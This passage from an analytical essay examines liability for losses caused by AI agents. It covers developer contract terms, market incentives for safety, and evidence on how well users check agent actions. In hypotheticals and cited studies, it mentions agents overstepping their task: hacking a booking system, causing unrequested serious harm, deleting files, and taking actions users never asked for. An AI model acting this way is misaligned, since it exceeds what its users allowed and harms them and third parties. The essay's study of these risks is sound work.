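Loyal Agents found that paying for a better consumer plan made no material difference to how the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok allocate risk. Business terms do allocate it differently. The table compares the US consumer terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement. OpenAI has since updated that agreement, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the same cap and compulsory arbitration in the newer version.

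| | OpenAI, consumer | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on ordinary claims | 12 months' fees or $100 | 12 months' fees | 6 months' fees or $100 | 12 months' fees |
| Promise about performance | None | Service will match its documentation | None | None |
| Strangers' claims the customer must cover | Any related to its use, if it is an organisation | Those about its applications or content, or its breaches of the agreement | Any related to its use | Those about its inputs or rule-breaking |
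| Does the developer cover copyright claims? | No | Yes, with no cap | No | Yes, with no cap |
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | Arbitration | Courts | Arbitration |

The liability caps in the business terms protect both the customer and the developer, and they are higher because businesses pay more. OpenAI's cap also doesn't apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent. Anthropic's business terms would still do little for a company like PocketOS, because they exclude compensation for lost data.

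State of AI, a website that collects figures on AI contracts, reports that 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability, a March 2025 finding it attributes to TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. Only 33 per cent cover customers against intellectual-property claims, and 17 per cent of contracts promise that the product will match its documentation. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, since the same list wrongly gives Anthropic's consumer cap as its business cap.

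### One loss, followed down the chain

Suppose a software company builds a payments agent for hotels on an OpenAI model. The company paid OpenAI $60,000 last year and charges each hotel $6,000 a year. Its contracts follow OpenAI's approach: they cap its liability at 12 months' fees and require the customer to indemnify it. The agent then sends $200,000 in refunds to the wrong people, and nobody can get the money back.

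The hotel can recover at most $6,000 from the software company, so it bears at least $194,000 of the loss. The software company can try to reclaim the $6,000 from OpenAI, but it has to show that the model didn't match its documentation or that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI would pay at most 3 per cent of the loss this way, even though its own cap is $60,000, because the smallest cap in the chain limits what can be claimed from companies further up.

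The hotel never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so it could also try suing OpenAI directly. The software company can make that harder by adding a clause that extends the cap to its suppliers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own consumer terms. If the clause holds, the hotel's contract with the software company protects OpenAI too.

Suppose the agent instead breaks into another firm's booking system and does $200,000 of damage. That firm, which has signed nothing, sues OpenAI and wins. OpenAI can then recover the money from the software company, because business customers indemnify it against claims about the applications they build. OpenAI's caps don't apply to indemnities, so the software company owes the full $200,000. It turns to the hotel, which gave it a similar indemnity. If the hotel can pay, it bears the loss.

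The terms therefore cap a customer's claim against its supplier but not the supplier's claim on the customer's indemnity. Insolvency can stop a supplier from passing a loss down to its customers. If the hotel and the software company can raise only $80,000 between them, OpenAI bears the remaining $120,000. If the court had found that OpenAI owed nothing, the injured firm could recover only from the other two and would bear that $120,000 itself.

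Anthropic requires a narrower indemnity from business customers. They must cover claims related to their inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules, except to the extent that a claim arises from the company's own violations of law. If a faulty model harms a third party while the customer is using it as intended, Anthropic might therefore bear the loss. But almost anything an agent does is related to some input, so the customer might still have to cover it.

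Companies in the middle of the chain pass responsibility on. In its *Platform Terms of Service*, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes customers responsible for all uses of its services. Some of the businesses that agents deal with have signed contracts too. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, which apply to shops that send it their product listings, cap OpenAI's liability at $1,000 and require the shop to indemnify it. The shop isn't a party to the user's contract, but its own contract with OpenAI leaves it with less protection than a firm that never signed anything.

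### Where the transfer stops

Consumer law voids some clauses, but which ones depends on the country. In its European consumer terms, Anthropic doesn't limit its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but it still caps its liability for most other losses at six months' fees or €100. It accepts a legal duty to provide a service of satisfactory quality and lets consumers in the European Economic Area sue in their local courts. The liability section doesn't require users to indemnify Anthropic.

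A developer that ships the same agent everywhere will base its safety spending on the average share of losses it bears across its markets. European rules might therefore give American users slightly safer agents, paid for partly by Europeans. Pandit and colleagues found that DeepSeek has tried to avoid such rules by applying only Chinese law, wherever the customer lives.

Large customers can ask for different terms, but it is hard to know how much they get because most negotiated contracts are confidential. OpenAI has had a version of its enterprise agreement for US government buyers since 2024, and it still makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". Loyal Agents points out that a deployer could also give its own customers more protection than the model developer gives it. The deployer would then be taking on a risk that it can't pass back to the developer.

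### When developers accept liability

Copyright is the main exception. If someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over a model's output, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to pay, and neither caps the amount. Anthropic's promise also covers claims about the data it used for training. Anthropic can inspect that data but its customers can't, so the contract puts the loss on the least-cost avoider. Users of free versions generally don't get this protection, as JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* explains.

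A customer loses OpenAI's cover if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". Anthropic's business terms set no condition about filters, but the customer must be paying for the service and following the rules. Anthropic also won't pay to the extent that a claim arises from changes the customer made, or from combining the output with somebody else's technology. That last exclusion could matter a lot for agents, which mostly work with other companies' software.

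OpenAI's condition is sensible because it gives the customer a reason to leave the filter on, while the developer has a reason to build a good filter because it pays when the filter fails. Each does the part it can do easily. The weakness is that the developer writes the conditions and chooses which products to cover. OpenAI excludes a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, as well as test versions of its products, which are presumably the most likely to go wrong.

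Buyers can also learn something about an agent's safety from the developer's promise to pay that they couldn't find out for themselves. In the worked example, a developer with the confirmation step and the undo feature can offer full compensation for $19, while a rival with no safeguards would have to charge $40. Buyers don't need to test either agent, because the careless developer can't afford to match the offer. This works only if the developer can pay and can't quietly withdraw the promise later. Under OpenAI's business agreement, OpenAI can't materially reduce its copyright protection for output without the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its business terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

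Neither company makes a comparable promise in these contracts about what its agents do. Either could offer to refund mistaken payments as long as the user had left the confirmation step on. For those losses, s would rise from about 0.1 to 1, and the developer in the worked example would buy both safeguards without any change in the law. A developer with safe agents might still not make this offer, because losses depend heavily on what customers connect an agent to, and it may not yet have enough accident records to set a price. But limiting refunds to, say, $500 per payment would avoid most of that difficulty, so a developer that won't offer even this either expects many mistaken payments or sees no commercial gain in covering them.

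## Whether buyers notice the transfer and make developers pay for it

A developer that refuses to pay for its agent's mistakes suffers for it only if customers notice and respond. The price pass-through, λ, measures how strongly they respond. In the worked example, a developer whose contract makes it pay a tenth of users' losses will add the confirmation step if λ is at least 0.06, and the undo feature if λ is at least 0.56. Nobody seems to have measured λ for AI agents, but research on how people buy software and other risky products gives some idea of its size.

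### How many buyers read the terms

Almost nobody reads a software licence before buying. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part.

An earlier version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), used data from households that had installed a program recording each page they visited and for how long. It generously counted anyone who kept the licence open for at least a second as a reader, yet found readers on only 55 of 120,545 visits to sites selling software. Half of these readers spent 29 seconds or less on the licence, although a typical one of about 2,300 words takes eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers didn't learn about the terms elsewhere either. Only three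 shoppers had looked at a page about software licences on any of 25 popular review and technology sites.

In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler tracked 47,399 households and found that making shoppers click "I agree" raised the share who opened the licence by only about 0.36 percentage points.

The 2009 study's data come from January 2007, before people could ask an AI model to summarise a licence. Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding a licence, because licences are very easy to find online. An AI summary reduces that effort, but people still have to think to ask for it, and a summary of the contract won't show how often the agent makes mistakes.

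The terms that buyers ignore mostly favour the seller. Marotta-Wurgler (2007), in *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, compared 647 software licences with the legal rules that apply when a contract doesn't address an issue. Almost all the licences were worse for the buyer overall than those rules. Larger companies had more one-sided terms, and business buyers got much the same terms as the general public. Using the same licences, Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, found little evidence that weak competition caused the one-sided terms. That makes sense if buyers don't read the terms, since a company can't win customers with a clause they never see.

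This is weaker evidence about λ than it seems. A user who assumes that every contract leaves them with the loss doesn't need to read one, and will pay more for a safer agent if they can recognise it. Informed buyers might also choose one-sided terms if they preferred a lower price. The studies do show that a developer offering better terms has to advertise them, because buyers will give it almost no credit for terms that appear only in the licence.

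### Why a safer agent may not earn more

Even buyers who know they will bear the loss may misjudge its size. *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (Spence, 1977) analyses markets where buyers are wrong about how often products fail. If they underestimate the risk, they won't pay enough for reliability, so producers supply too little of it.

Suppose users of the agent in the worked example believe every risk is a third of its true size. The undo feature saves each of them $10 a year, but they value it at $3.33. λ is one third, so the developer adds the confirmation step but leaves out the undo feature. If users instead believe every risk is twice its true size, λ is 2 and the developer even adds the checking model, which costs more than it saves. These errors matter only if they change what users will pay for a safeguard. Someone who overestimates the harm from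 every agent by the same $20 will still value the undo feature correctly.

Buyers may also be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that this can drive good products out of the market as well as remove the reward for quality. Buyers who can't recognise a good car offer a price based on the average one. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and the price falls again.

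The same could happen to careful developers. Suppose half of all agents have both safeguards, which cost $9 per user and leave each user with an expected loss of $10. The rest have no safeguards, cost nothing extra and leave an expected loss of $40. Users would pay $30 for an agent that never failed. Since they can't tell the two kinds apart, they expect to lose $25 and will pay only $5. The careful developers can't cover their costs, so they leave the market. Users then expect to lose $40 from any agent and stop buying, even though an agent with both safeguards would have been worth $11 more to them than it cost. People haven't stopped buying AI agents, so they must either get much more value from them than in this example or know something about which ones to trust. Even if the market survives, careful developers could still lose out.

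Sellers have some reason to keep buyers uninformed. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competition may not expose a hidden cost, such as expensive ink for a cheap printer. Some buyers compare only printer prices and later overpay for ink. A rival could sell a more expensive printer with cheaper ink and advertise the difference. But buyers who learn about ink costs from the ads may do even better by buying the cheap printer and printing very little, so the rival gains nothing from advertising.

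A disclaimer can work in a similar way. A developer that pays no compensation can charge less for its agent. If a rival offers full compensation and explains why it matters, some of the people it convinces will keep the cheaper agent and not connect it to their bank account. That works poorly for people who need an agent to make payments, so the rival should find them easier to win over.

Hillman and Barakat (2009), in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, found that virtually all the software companies they sampled made promises about quality on their websites but disclaimed warranties in their licences.

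Insurance can weaken buyers' interest in safety too. Hanson and Logue, in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, argue that people's own insurers rarely adjust premiums based on which products their customers use. Someone who buys a safer power mower pays the same for health insurance as someone who buys a dangerous one. Likewise, a user who expects their insurer to cover an agent's mistakes has less reason to pay for an agent that makes fewer of them.

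### Whether a few informed buyers are enough

Schwartz and Wilde's *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979) argues that buyers can get good terms even if most of them are uninformed. A seller that can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer everyone the same terms, and those terms will be good if enough careful buyers would otherwise go elsewhere. Both scholars and judges have used this argument against regulating standard contracts.

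How many is enough depends on the profit at stake. Suppose a good term costs the seller c per customer, each sale earns a margin of m before that cost, and a share α of buyers will refuse to buy without it. The seller earns m − c per potential customer with the good term and (1 − α)m without it. It therefore offers the term if

α ≥ c/m

In the 2009 version of their study, Bakos and colleagues made this calculation for a year of software support, which costs roughly 20 per cent of the software's price. Ignoring other costs, a fifth of buyers would have to insist on support, about 200 times the share who opened a licence.

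It may take far fewer informed buyers to make developers add safeguards to AI agents. Suppose a subscription costs $240 a year and half goes on computing and other running costs, leaving a margin of $120. The undo feature costs $6 per user, so the developer will add it if 5 per cent of customers would leave without it. Customers don't have to read contracts, because a reviewer can tell them whether an agent has an undo feature.

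But few informed users would leave because their agent lacks the undo feature. It saves the average user only $10 a year, and agents differ in ways that matter much more, such as how well they do the user's work. If only one informed user in ten would switch, half of all customers would have to be informed for 5% to leave. The argument is stronger for safeguards that prevent large losses, or when competing agents are otherwise very similar.

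It also assumes that developers treat careful and careless buyers alike. A bank's lawyers can negotiate a separate contract, and some safety features may be available only to business accounts. In that case, the bank's caution doesn't protect a person with a $20 subscription.

Schwartz later moved away from relying on consumers to read contracts. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, which he co-wrote, calls the ideal of a duty to read unworkable. It proposes letting sellers enforce terms that are worse than consumers expect only if the sellers put those terms in a standard warning box. A developer might use the box to warn that it will refund at most $240 if its agent empties a bank account.

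### Reputation and the case against product liability

Reputation can give a developer a reason to make its agents safe even if nobody reads the contract, and the licence studies don't test this effect. However, accidents are so rare that most users learn little from their own experience. In the worked example, 98 per cent of users go a year without a loss if the agent has neither safeguard, compared with 99.5 per cent if it has both.

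News and reviews can combine many people's experiences, as long as somebody knows which agent was responsible. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, includes an October 2026 case in which possible agents searched newspaper archives, but the model and its operator are unknown. Frequent updates also make a model's record less useful for judging the version that replaces it.

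Shoppers in the 2009 study were more likely to open the licences of small companies, perhaps because they trusted the large ones. Yet Marotta-Wurgler found that larger companies had more one-sided terms. The shoppers' trust and the one-sided terms could both be reasonable if large companies treat customers better than their contracts require and enforce the harsh terms only against dishonest claims. A developer might well refund a $50 mistake to avoid a bad review, but it is less likely to refund a $50,000 one.

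Fine print may also soften buyers' reaction when something goes wrong. In four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that clauses people hadn't read when they signed still harmed them psychologically once they discovered they had been deceived. If people treat the clause as final and don't complain, the company's reputation suffers less.

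Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, think the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Market pressure is often strong, because a company whose products hurt its customers loses sales, and many products must meet safety regulations anyway. Liability may then add little safety while still costing a lot to run.

Goldberg and Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the evidence was too thin to show that liability does so little for safety. They also objected to judging liability only by its costs and benefits, because it lets injured people hold the company that wronged them to account. The second point is a good reason to have product liability even where λ is high, but it has no bearing on how much safety work developers do.

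Polinsky and Shavell's point about costs matters for AI agents. The table shows the effect of making the developer that pays a tenth of users' losses pay for all of them.

| λ | Saved by better safeguards | Extra compensation paid | Legal cost per extra dollar of compensation that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.1m | $0.6m | $3.50 |
| 0.3 | $0.4m | $0.8m | $0.50 |
| 1 | $0 | $0.9m | $0 |

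If buyers barely respond to risk, liability is worth having even when legal fees exceed what victims receive. At λ = 0.3, it is worth having only if claims are cheap to settle. A lawsuit over a $2,000 loss could easily use up the whole benefit, but an automatic refund probably wouldn't. The case for developer liability therefore depends on how people claim as well as on who pays.

The argument that markets and regulation already push companies to make their products safe is weaker for AI agents than for most products. Buyers know little about the risk, and Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would regulate the most advanced models.

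### Why rational buyers may give up too much protection

There is reason to restrict disclaimers even when buyers aren't misinformed. *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?* (Choi and Spier, 2014) models a competitive market in which everyone is rational, but consumers can't see how careful a manufacturer is and manufacturers can't see which consumers are likely to have accidents. Promising to pay damages gives a manufacturer a reason to take care, but manufacturers can attract low-risk consumers by promising smaller damages in exchange for a lower price.

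The worked example can show how this lowers safety. Suppose half the users are light users, who would lose an average of $28 a year without safeguards, and half are heavy users, who would lose $52. Each safeguard halves the loss, as before. A developer that promises full compensation still installs the confirmation step and the undo feature and charges everyone $19.

A rival now charges $10 and offers to pay half of each loss. Since it pays only half, it installs the confirmation step but not the undo feature. A light user expects to lose $14 and get $7 back, so the full cost is $17, less than the first developer's $19. For a heavy user the full cost would be $23, so heavy users stay with the first developer. That developer has lost the customers who cost it least, so it has to raise its price to $22.

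Light users chose sensibly, but their agent now has no undo feature. With both safeguards, serving them would cost only $16. No developer can offer them full compensation at that price, because heavy users would buy it too. Light users also wouldn't believe a developer that promised to install the undo feature without paying enough compensation to make installing it worthwhile for the developer. The average full cost per user has risen from $19 to $19.50.

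A ban on waivers would bring the average back to $19. Choi and Spier find that society may therefore be better off if the parties can't waive some of the liability. But the ban would also keep some light users from buying the agent. Someone who values it at $18 would buy it under the rival's contract but not at $19. Developers that can see what their agents do might avoid the problem by charging heavy users more.

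In the model in Hua and Spier (2019), *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, a firm voluntarily accepts liability and invests enough in safety if the customers who have the most accidents benefit least from the product, net of their losses. If those customers benefit most, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little. People who use AI agents all day probably have more accidents and also benefit more, so developers in this model would use the kind of disclaimers they use in practice.

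### What buyers can find out about an agent's safety

Developers publish little about the safety of their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. The index's *Further Details* page adds that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous systems.

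An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute for an evaluation of the agent, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code had information in all eight safety categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had it in one. So developers can disclose safety information, but buyers can't compare agents if most developers don't.

More recent evidence shows some signs of progress. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 20 of 26 organisations that build or deploy agents reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools and the data it can reach. These organisations had submitted reports on their AI governance, so they are probably more careful than most. Buyers also can't tell from a company's process for assessing risk how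 often its agent loses people's money.

Agents made for businesses had the least public information about safety, although business buyers might be expected to know more. Staufer and colleagues found that 66 per cent of the safety entries were empty for enterprise agents, against 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat agents. Vendors may give customers more information in private. But when HubSpot reported that a security firm had tested Breeze, its product that lets businesses build their own agents, it didn't publish the methods or results. HubSpot's customers can set the agent's permissions but can't inspect the model underneath.

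Businesses can run trials, but a trial's value depends heavily on its size. Suppose a company gives an agent to 400 employees for three months, and they face the same risks as users in the worked example. With no safeguards, the company has a 13 per cent chance of seeing no losses. With both safeguards, the chance is 61 per cent, so a trial without losses is decent evidence that the agent is safe. For a firm with ten employees, the chances are 95 and 99 per cent, so a trial without losses is almost no evidence of safety. A business with technical staff can learn faster by setting traps, such as a fake invoice or a copy of a database that the agent has no reason to delete.

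Buyers can easily check whether an agent has a confirmation step or an undo feature, but hardly any can tell how much work went into training the model to respect other people's data. λ is therefore likely to be higher for visible features than for training, even within the same product. Visible features don't always help sales, though, because a confirmation step interrupts people who bought an agent to save time, and some of them will prefer a product without one.

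For consumers and small businesses, a reasonable guess is that λ is between 0 and 0.3, and close to 0 for safety work they can't see. At those values, developers would still have reason to keep some cheap, visible safeguards, but not the undo feature. For a large company that tests agents and negotiates its contract, λ could well be above 0.56. The exception, as in Tsoy's model, is when the developer has too little bargaining power to recover enough of the value of safety through its fees.

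Large customers' caution may still help everyone else. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. If a bank's tests lead a developer to retrain the model, people with ordinary subscriptions get the safer model too. They don't benefit if the developer fixes the problem with a setting that only the bank can use.

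## What users do to prevent harm when the loss is theirs

Besides choosing which agents to buy, users affect safety when they set an agent's tasks and permissions and decide whether to check its work. The best argument for user liability is that it gives them a reason to do these things carefully.

### Why full compensation makes users less careful

A developer can build in a spending limit, but only the user knows whether a $900 payment is a hotel bill or a mistake. The user also decides whether to connect the agent to an account holding $200 or one holding $20,000. If the developer refunds every loss, the user has little reason to choose the smaller account, beyond avoiding the trouble of making a claim. Developers could charge more for risky uses they can see, but they can't see how carefully a user reads a request before approving it.

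Suppose users in the worked example can review large payments before the agent makes them. This costs each user $2 of time a year and catches 30 per cent of incidents. If users bear all the losses and the agent has no safeguards, reviewing payments cuts each user's expected loss from $40 to $28, so they do it. If the developer covers all the losses, reviewing saves users nothing, so they stop.

When λ is zero, making only users liable costs $3.0 million a year, of which $0.2 million is users' time and $2.8 million is harm. Full developer liability costs $1.9 million, as before. The total is lower because the confirmation step and the undo feature prevent much more harm than users' reviews do.

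User liability does better when buyers respond to risk. At λ = 0.3, the developer adds the confirmation step even if it owes nothing. If users also review payments, the total cost falls to $1.9 million, the same as under developer liability. Since 0.3 is the top of the plausible range for consumers, this is a serious point in favour of user liability, provided that users catch 30 per cent of incidents.

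Once the agent has both safeguards, no split of each loss between users and the developer leads users to review payments and the developer to keep the undo feature. Users review payments only if they bear at least two-thirds of each loss, and the developer keeps the undo feature only if it bears at least 86 per cent.

How much care users take also depends on how accurate they think the AI is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models an AI that advises a user whose decision may harm a stranger. Full user liability is best if the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly and can pay damages. But a user who overestimates the AI's accuracy puts too little thought into the decision, and the manufacturer can profit from this mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Making the manufacturer bear part of the loss can then improve the AI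 and, under some conditions, make the user more careful.

### An expert, an AI adviser and a costly check

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, give the fullest account of the trade-off between users' checks and developers' safety work. Their user is an expert, such as a doctor or a lawyer, and events run in this order:

1. The developer can pay to make its AI more accurate than a baseline that everyone knows. Nobody outside the company sees this investment. The developer also sets a price.
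2. The expert sees the price and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI advises for or against a risky choice, such as surgery. Reliable advice is always right. A hallucination, which is plausible but invented output, is no better than a coin toss.
4. The expert can pay to check the advice. The check exposes some hallucinations and never rejects reliable advice.
5. The expert takes the risk or plays safe. If the risk turns out badly, it harms a third party and damages the expert's reputation.

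In the paper's numerical example, the risky choice is worth 4 to the expert but has a 30 per cent chance of doing 20 of harm to someone else and 4 to the expert's reputation. The expected loss is 7.2, which exceeds the gain, so an expert without the AI should make the safe choice. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80 per cent of hallucinations.

Under operator liability, the expert pays for the harm. With these numbers, the expert ignores the AI's encouragement if the AI is reliable less than 14 per cent of the time, checks it between 14 and 89 per cent, and follows it unchecked above that. These choices are the best for society given the AI's accuracy, because the expert bears the cost of both the checking and the harm.

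If the developer pays for harm that follows from its AI's advice, the expert risks only their reputation. Their expected loss is at most 1.2, against a gain of 4, so they take the risk whenever the AI encourages it and never check its advice. Among experts who care more about their reputation, some check more than they should, and others avoid an AI they would have used under operator liability because they know they won't check it.

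Operator liability has the opposite weakness, which is that the developer invests nothing in accuracy. It can't charge more for accuracy that buyers can't see, and it doesn't pay for the harm, so accuracy stays at the baseline. Developer liability gives it a reason to invest, though it still invests less than is ideal. In the illustration, a developer that must pay for harm raises reliability from 50 to about 63 per cent.

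Operator liability can therefore be better only where it leads to worthwhile checks. With these numbers, it is better until the baseline reaches about 65 per cent, when the AI's advice is right about 83 per cent of the time. Above that, developer liability is better, because there are fewer hallucinations for a check to catch as the technology improves, while hidden investment still depends on the developer's liability. Developer liability is also better whenever the risk is worth taking without any advice, because the expert then behaves the same way under both rules.

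These results depend on buyers being unable to see the developer's safety work. If they could see it, operator liability would be best in every case, as in Hay and Spier's model with users who can pay. So developer liability is more attractive for hidden safety training than for a visible undo button. The expert in the model also has only one piece of advice to check, which is much easier than supervising an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

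### Making compensation depend on checking

Under conditional liability, the developer pays unless the user failed to check. In the worked example, a user who skips the reviews bears an expected loss of $10 even when the agent has both safeguards, so the user gains by spending $2 on reviews to pass that loss to the developer. The developer expects users to check and to claim for whatever they miss, so it keeps both safeguards. The table assumes λ is zero.

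| Who pays | Do users review payments? | Safeguards | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users | Yes | None | $3.0m |
| Only the developer | No | Confirmation step and undo feature | $1.9m |
| The developer, unless the user failed to check | Yes | Confirmation step and undo feature | $1.8m |

Conditional liability gives developers and users a stronger reason to be careful than dividing the loss can, because each side faces the whole loss if it is careless. OpenAI's terms already tell users to review what its agents do, but users who comply still bear nearly all of a large loss. Conditional liability would reduce the loss they bear in return for complying.

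De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule leaves few cases in which operator liability is better. The rule also leads some experts to check only to escape liability and then ignore what they find. If the AI is so accurate that nobody checks, the developer owes nothing and stops investing, so full developer liability works better in that case.

Proving that the user checked is a bigger obstacle for agents. A log can record that a user clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. If a click counts as a check, everyone will click, and the developer will pay for almost every loss. Otherwise, most users will have no way to prove that they checked, and the loss will stay with them. The rule suits checks that leave better evidence, such as a second person's signature on a large payment or a spending limit set in advance.

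### How often users check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

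The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. But Anthropic's records of real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users choose between the two modes, so the groups may differ in other ways.

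Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Respondents who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but knowing the danger evidently didn't make these respondents careful.

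People without a software background did much better in a simpler test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task. The only one most of them approved was a phone call to the airport, which 30 of 34 allowed. Twelve let the agent read their private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. No real money was at stake, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance the agent offered to buy.

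Yan also tested standing rules, which should suit people who don't want constant interruptions. Participants could set a rule to allow an action, forbid it, or make the agent ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of such actions, yet felt no less in control than the others.

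The two experiments lead to opposite conclusions in the worked example. In the table, λ is again zero and checking still costs $2 per user.

| Share of incidents that users catch | Only users liable | Only the developer liable | Conditional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6 per cent (Anthropic's testers) | $3.7m | $1.9m | $2.0m |
| 30 per cent (worked example) | $3.0m | $1.9m | $1.8m |
| 59.6 per cent (Yan's participants) | $1.8m | $1.9m | $1.3m |

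User liability works better than developer liability only if users catch more than about 57 per cent of incidents. If they catch 30 per cent, conditional liability is the best of the three rules, but if they catch only 13.6 per cent, it makes them spend more on checking than the checks save. Most consumer agents probably fall between the two experiments. Someone approving a single flight booking is better placed to catch a problem than Yan's participants were, while someone approving their fiftieth command of the afternoon is closer to Anthropic's testers.

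Checking also takes time, about eight seconds per decision for Yan's participants. A user in the worked example who values their time at $30 an hour would spend at most 24 minutes a year to save $12. That is enough time for about 180 decisions, and a coding agent can ask for that many in a day. It therefore isn't sensible for this user to read every request, even if they bear the whole loss.

Restricting an agent's permissions takes much less time, so user liability should have more effect there, but the evidence isn't encouraging. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve certain commands in advance, according to Anthropic, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Under Anthropic's terms, most of these users would have borne any loss themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*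 (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how many careful users avoided trouble.

### Whether a bigger loss makes people check better

In theory, it should. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts an AI's answer if

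P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − e/(r + b)

where e is the effort of working out the answer, r is the reward for getting it right and b is the penalty for getting it wrong. If effort costs $1 and the reward and penalty add up to $10, the person accepts an AI that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than they are. Raising the penalty to make the total $100 cuts this to one point. User liability is a way of raising b.

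Holstein and colleagues tested how rewards affected 180 people identifying distorted images with an AI's help. A bonus for correct independent answers, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results. When the bonus applied to every image, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. So incentives can work if they direct people's effort to the right cases. Liability does this badly, because users learn only after a loss which action needed their attention.

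Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes could make people follow wrong AI advice more often. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional disease from images of virtual creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Some could lose a £1.50 bonus. Others could lose a £4.50 bonus and believed that the disease was life-threatening. The second group took longer but followed wrong advice more often. The study was small, and the second group also had to be more accurate to keep its bonus, so pressure to meet a hard target may explain part of the result.

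Expertise helps users catch an AI's errors, although less than De Chiara's model of a careful expert might suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced.

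People sometimes trust AI too little rather than too much. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people made less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. But giving an AI's predictions too little weight doesn't help a user who has to notice one bad action among hundreds.

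The choice of liability rule should depend on how much more people check when the loss is theirs than when someone else will pay. None of these studies measured that difference for AI agents. The closest evidence concerns pilots after the law cut aircraft makers' liability, and bank customers who can expect a refund after fraud. Compensated users would still have some reasons to be careful, since money doesn't restore a deleted photograph or the time spent claiming a refund.

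### The moral crumple zone

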